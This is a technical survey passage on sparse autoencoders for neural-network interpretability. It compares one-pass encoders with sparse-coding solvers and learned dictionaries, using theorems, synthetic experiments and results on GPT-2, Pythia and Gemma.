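Suppose three atoms of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and at most two are active at once, with positive coefficients. Every activation then lies between two neighbouring atoms, so only one such code fits it, and a solver can find that code.

An encoder that uses the atoms as its rows often can't recover the correct code. For the activation $a_1$, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU gives the correct code, $(1, 0, 0)$. For $a_1 + a_2$, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both coefficients are half their true size. For $a_1 + 0.4\,a_2$, the scores are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU sets the second latent to zero. Doubling the encoder's rows would correct the code for $a_1 + a_2$, but the code for $a_1$ alone would then be twice as large as it should be.

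O'Neill and colleagues prove that no choice of weights solves this problem if a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and at least two atoms can be active together. Write $w_i$ for the encoder row of latent $i$. Their proof for a ReLU encoder runs as follows:

1. When only atom $i$ is active, with strength 1, latent $i$ must equal 1, so $w_i^\top a_i = 1$.
2. When atoms $i$ and $j$ are both active with strength 1, latent $i$ must still equal 1. Its score is now $w_i^\top a_i + w_i^\top a_j$, so $w_i^\top a_j = 0$.
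3. This holds for every pair, so $W_{\text{enc}} D$ must be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$.
4. But $W_{\text{enc}} D$ is the product of an $m \times d$ matrix and a $d \times m$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $m$.

In the example, the row for $a_1$ would have to be perpendicular to both $a_2$ and $a_3$. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a row of zeros can't detect anything. O'Neill and colleagues note that the result also holds for encoders with biases.

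A similar argument covers TopK and JumpReLU. These rules select latents differently from ReLU but leave the selected values unchanged. Suppose atoms $i$ and $j$ are both active, and only the strength of $j$ increases. Latent $i$ must stay the same, so $w_i^\top a_j$ must again be zero, and the contradiction follows. The theorem does not apply to the earlier dictionary for which TopK was right at every scale, because that dictionary had only one active atom.

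For TopK, though, the error may be easy to repair. With the three atoms at 120 degrees and $k = 2$, TopK always selects the right two latents, and a least-squares fit on those two gives their exact strengths. Errors are harder to repair when the encoder selects the wrong latents, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often that happens.

The theorem is also compatible with older proofs that autoencoders can recover sparse codes, including two from 2018 and 2019 that O'Neill and colleagues discuss. Those proofs assume random codes and encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary, and they allow small errors or a small chance of failure, while the theorem is about recovering every sparse code exactly. It also applies only to encoders that make a single pass, so an encoder that repeatedly corrects its estimate, like LISTA, can do better.

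### When the evidence is uncertain

When activations are noisy, even a perfect solver can't always determine whether a feature is present, and can at best compute the probability that it is. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that when atoms overlap, an encoder with one fixed projection per latent can't compute this probability exactly.

The proposition assumes that each feature is independently on or off, that an active feature contributes its atom to the activation, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The proof looks at the log-odds that a feature is active, meaning the logarithm of the probability that it is active divided by the probability that it isn't. With two atoms, the gradient of the log-odds for the first is

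$$a_1 - \delta(x)\,a_2, \qquad \delta(x) = P(z_2 = 1 \mid x, z_1 = 0) - P(z_2 = 1 \mid x, z_1 = 1).$$

If the activation makes it clear whether $a_2$ is present, $\delta$ is close to zero and only the component along $a_1$ matters. If the activation leaves this unclear, part of the evidence for $a_1$ could equally come from $a_2$, so the gradient of the log-odds tilts away from $a_2$. The gradient's direction therefore depends on the activation. A function of one fixed projection always has its gradient along the same line, so it can't match the log-odds unless the two atoms are perpendicular or parallel.

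The paper illustrates this with a lawn that could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. The sprinkler doesn't reach the roof, but a wet roof makes rain more likely and so makes the sprinkler less likely, an effect statisticians call *explaining away*.

The direction can change more when the features are strong relative to the noise. If both atoms have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, $\delta$ never exceeds 0.15. If they are five times as long, $\delta$ can reach almost 1, and the best direction ranges from $a_1$ to nearly $a_1 - a_2$. So the proposition matters most for strong, overlapping features that are often alternative explanations for the same activation.

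It covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, as well as BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, which compares the latents with one another.

### Does training find the right atoms?

Both results concern the encoder and would hold even with a perfect dictionary. Two papers from 2025 examine what an SAE learns when it also has to find the dictionary, and their conclusions differ.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty, for true atoms that form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They conclude that the true atoms minimise the SAE's reconstruction error, but that the resulting codes are generally wrong. In one of their examples, the atoms are again at 120 degrees and the three features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns $(0.3,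 0, 0)$.

Only part of this error comes from the encoder. The three atoms add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged. L1 minimisation would return $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, and no method could recover the original strengths from the activation alone. In another of their examples, two opposite atoms are active together, and the SAE returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ instead of $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$. L1 minimisation would give the same answer, so none of that error comes from the encoder.

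The true atoms also can't be optimal at every width. Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE with $2d$ latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly by using each coordinate direction and its opposite as atoms. For the three atoms at 120 degrees, four latents are enough. The true atoms leave an error whenever two features are active together, so the coordinate directions would give a lower reconstruction error, even though they have nothing to do with the features.

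Cui and colleagues also prove that as features become extremely sparse, so that almost every activation contains at most one, the true atoms are optimal and the codes are correct. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, no other dictionary does as well. But they assume that no two atoms have a positive cosine similarity. At most $2d$ vectors can meet this condition in $d$ dimensions, so the limit for GPT-2 Small is 1,536 atoms. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to dictionaries with 16 atoms per dimension, however sparse the features are.

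*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a different training method does recover the features. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent is active, because too high a bias would let it respond to many unrelated features and too low a bias would leave it dead. The theorem assumes that activations are sparse, nonnegative sums of features drawn from a particular statistical model. It allows more features than dimensions but requires the SAE to be wide enough for some latents to start with suitable weights. Chen and colleagues believe this was the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm.

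Their guarantee doesn't conflict with the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, because it concerns the directions of the features, and an SAE could learn every direction correctly and still compute inexact codes. A practical version of the method, tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features across runs. The guarantee doesn't cover that version on real activations.

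### Testing the encoder by itself

The simplest way to measure the encoder's error separately from the dictionary's is to train the encoder directly on the true codes. O'Neill and colleagues did this with synthetic data that had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared the standard one-pass encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have a hidden layer between the input and the code. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, reached an MCC about 0.1 higher, so the one-pass encoder made avoidable errors even when trained on the true codes.

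The gap was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. It remained when some features were much more common than others, although every encoder then scored higher. The MLPs needed more computation per step, but MLPs of every width overtook the standard encoder at about the same total training computation.

With the true dictionary fixed and the encoders trained to reconstruct activations, the MLPs again did almost 10% better than the standard encoder, and a solver did best. The best MCC was only about 0.75. By the rule of thumb for L1 minimisation, this problem needs about ten dimensions, but the data had eight. So some of the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect score probably arises because the activations don't determine their codes, which no encoder or dictionary could fix.

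When each method had to learn its own dictionary, however, a solver improved the codes only if training used it too. Sparse coding and the SAEs with MLP encoders both learned atoms about 10% closer to the true ones than the standard SAE did. This suggests that a better encoder helps mainly by improving the atoms during training, though the training set contained only 1,024 activations.

### A stronger encoder on GPT-2

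O'Neill and colleagues also trained an SAE with an MLP encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The encoder had one hidden layer of 8,448 units, half the number of dictionary atoms. The table compares it with the standard SAE and the sparse coding method, whose results appeared earlier. The F1 scores measure how well GPT-4o could use a description of a latent to predict when that latent was active, for 500 latents per method.

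| Method | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| SAE with MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder gave better reconstructions with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to describe. Better inference may not explain the gain in interpretability, since sparse coding also used stronger inference and showed no such gain, although its implementation was unoptimised. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the comparison can't separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's.

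### Features in new combinations

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data. A solver uses only the dictionary and the activation, so new combinations shouldn't affect it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by withholding certain combinations during training.

A linear classifier can fail on new combinations of features, as the three atoms at 120 degrees show. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. To decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, a linear classifier can project the activation onto a direction perpendicular to $a_2$, scaled so that $a_1$ scores 1. Since the atoms add up to zero, $a_3$ scores −1. On the training pairs, the score is either the strength of feature 1 or a negative number, so the classifier is always right. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the score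 is the strength of feature 1 minus the strength of feature 3. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, accuracy falls to 62.5%, and every error is a missed case of feature 1.

In a toy example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE encoder more capacity by adding a hidden layer of 256 units. The larger encoder recovered the features almost perfectly for the training pairs, but for the new pair it assigned activations to combinations from training. Reducing the amortisation gap on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee good codes on other data.

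The main experiments used 50 to 10,000 random atoms, usually with ten active. The number of dimensions followed the rule of thumb for L1 minimisation. In training, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and in testing only with features from the second half. Given the true dictionary, the iterative solver FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every width, with an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations. A classifier trained on these codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations. So the activations contained enough information for the solver to recover the codes.

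They then ran FISTA on the dictionaries of trained SAEs. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, roughly the same as with the SAE encoders. If the encoder were the main problem, FISTA should have raised the MCC close to the level reached with the true atoms. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference after 100 steps, because both versions converge to the same solution.

Part of the failure came from the solver's sparsity penalty. At 5,000 atoms, a stronger penalty raised the MCC on the ReLU SAE's dictionary to about 0.4, above the encoder's 0.25 but far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true atoms. The wrong atoms were off in direction rather than length, and rescaling them did not help.

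The encoders also selected the wrong latents. At 5,000 atoms, the TopK encoder kept the correct number of latents, ten, but only 3% of them were right. Recomputing their strengths by least squares made the codes worse.

### Why classical dictionary learning failed too

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries without an encoder, by alternating between running FISTA and updating the atoms. With 100 atoms, this worked much better than most of the SAEs. The learned atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones. At up to 500 atoms, classifiers trained on the codes were about 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for classifiers trained on the raw activations.

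The method failed on dictionaries of more than 1,000 atoms. The average cosine similarity was about 0.25 at 5,000 atoms, and the MCC was about 0.3 at 10,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem.

A shortage of data may explain much of this failure. Every dictionary in the comparison was trained on 5,000 activations with ten active features each, so each feature appeared about 100 times with 500 atoms but only about ten times with 5,000. In a separate test with 100 atoms, the MCC was about 0.5 when each feature appeared about ten times and 0.98 when it appeared about 100 times. Too few examples of each feature would explain these results at least as well as a limit on width would.

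With 100 atoms, the baseline ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents on every input, although only ten features were present. About 10% of those active latents were correct, the same as if every latent had been active. Their sparsity penalty was probably much too weak. More data helped the ReLU SAE little and made the JumpReLU SAE worse.

TopK did better with 100 atoms, because it always keeps the right number of latents. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used its dictionary as a starting point for classical dictionary learning, the MCC on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. A random start needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. But TopK's MCC at the same width levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 in the test that varied the amount of data. The paper doesn't resolve this discrepancy,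 so its results for TopK at small widths are less certain than those for the solver with the true dictionary.

### Small gains on real models

On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well classifiers performed on the codes. They used eight text-classification datasets and trained every method with three seeds.

| Model | Atoms | Dictionary learning with FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
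|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

The gain on Pythia is about as large as the uncertainty in the score for raw activations. On Gemma, the new codes beat those of the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, but beat the raw activations by only 0.17 points on average. Because the classifiers could combine any number of latents, their scores measure how much information the codes preserve, not whether single latents match features. None of the datasets holds out combinations of concepts, the condition that produced the largest differences in the synthetic tests.

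The experiment shows that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 atoms. The two methods used different dictionaries, so we can't tell whether the difference in their results came from the dictionary or the encoder.

### The same test with good dictionaries

Choi and colleagues repeated the solver test on synthetic data closer in size to real activations. The data had 768 dimensions, 3,072 to 12,288 random atoms and about 60 active atoms per input. They trained SAEs on a million activations for five passes. Even with 12,288 atoms, each atom was active in almost 5,000 of the million activations, about 500 times as many as in the earlier test with 5,000 atoms. They then kept each SAE's dictionary and recomputed the codes with FISTA.

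The table shows the results when all atoms were equally common. DCS here compares the SAE's atoms with the true ones. The last column gives the share of the gap between the encoder's MCC and 1 that the solver recovered.

| SAE | Atoms | DCS | MCC, encoder | MCC, solver | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
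| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

At 3,072 atoms, the ReLU SAE had learned almost the right dictionary, and most of the remaining error came from the encoder. The solver also raised the variance explained from 66% to 89%. The improvement in MCC doesn't come only from correcting the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, because scaling a latent by a constant doesn't change its correlation with the true code.

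At 12,288 atoms, the dictionaries were too poor for the solver to help much. The TopK SAE's DCS of 0.181 is only slightly better than chance, since a random vector's closest match among 12,288 random atoms has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. The TopK SAE still explained 40% of the variance. For the ReLU SAE, the solver lowered the variance explained from 27% to 25% because it used fewer latents.

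The solver's MCC depends mostly on the quality of the dictionary and very little on the type of SAE. The ReLU SAE (DCS 0.777) and the TopK SAE (DCS 0.810) gave MCCs within 0.003 of each other. Dictionary quality matters because a learned atom with cosine similarity $c$ to the true one can reproduce at most a fraction $c^2$ of that feature's squared length. The remaining $1 - c^2$ acts like noise, which the solver either leaves in place or fits with incorrect atoms. If all atoms were equally accurate, a DCS of 0.983 would leave about 3% of the squared length as noise, 0.777 would leave 40%, and 0.367 would leave 87%.

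This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Their solver helped little because most of their SAEs had learned poor atoms. Choi and colleagues also found little improvement when the atoms were poor, but a large one when they were good. The result of O'Neill and colleagues is consistent with this, since their solver helped with the true dictionary but not with the SAE's.

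### When does each part limit recovery?

For random atoms and about 60 active features in 768 dimensions, the encoder is the main limit once DCS is around 0.97 or higher, so replacing it with a solver makes sense, at least for activations that researchers want to study closely. With a DCS near 0.8, most of the error comes from the dictionary, and a solver gives a modest improvement. Below about 0.4, a solver barely helps. If an activation has too few dimensions for the number of active features, as in the smallest test of O'Neill and colleagues, neither a better encoder nor better atoms will recover the codes reliably.

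These figures describe a finished SAE. They don't show why its dictionary is bad, and the encoder may be partly to blame. During training, gradient descent moves atom $j$ in the direction

$$\sum_n z_{nj}\,(x_n - D z_n),$$

where $z_{nj}$ is the value of latent $j$ on activation $n$. If the encoder activates the latent on the wrong inputs, its atom moves towards whatever those inputs contain. The worse atom then makes it harder to select the right inputs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also treats the two errors as coupled for this reason.

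The best evidence that this matters comes from Choi and colleagues, whose method uses a solver throughout training. It recovered the atoms and codes almost perfectly at all four widths, including the one at which the SAEs had failed, so the data were sufficient and the dictionary error was avoidable. The method also refits the coefficients and discourages similar atoms from being active together, so the solver may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, swapping the encoder only after training, as in the table, probably understates how much error the encoder caused.

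Real SAEs are harder to place on this scale because nobody knows their DCS with the true features, but agreement between runs gives a rough estimate. Nelson and colleagues found a DCS of 0.81 between two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.84 on DINOv2. If two runs make unrelated errors and each has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the true atoms, their similarity with each other is about $c^2$, so $c$ would be about 0.9. If they share some errors, as absorption and hedging would cause, $c$ is lower. A value of 0.9 lies between those of the two TopK SAEs in the table for which a solver recovered 62% and 15% of the missing MCC. At that value, a solver would noticeably improve the codes, but wrong atoms would still cause much of the error.
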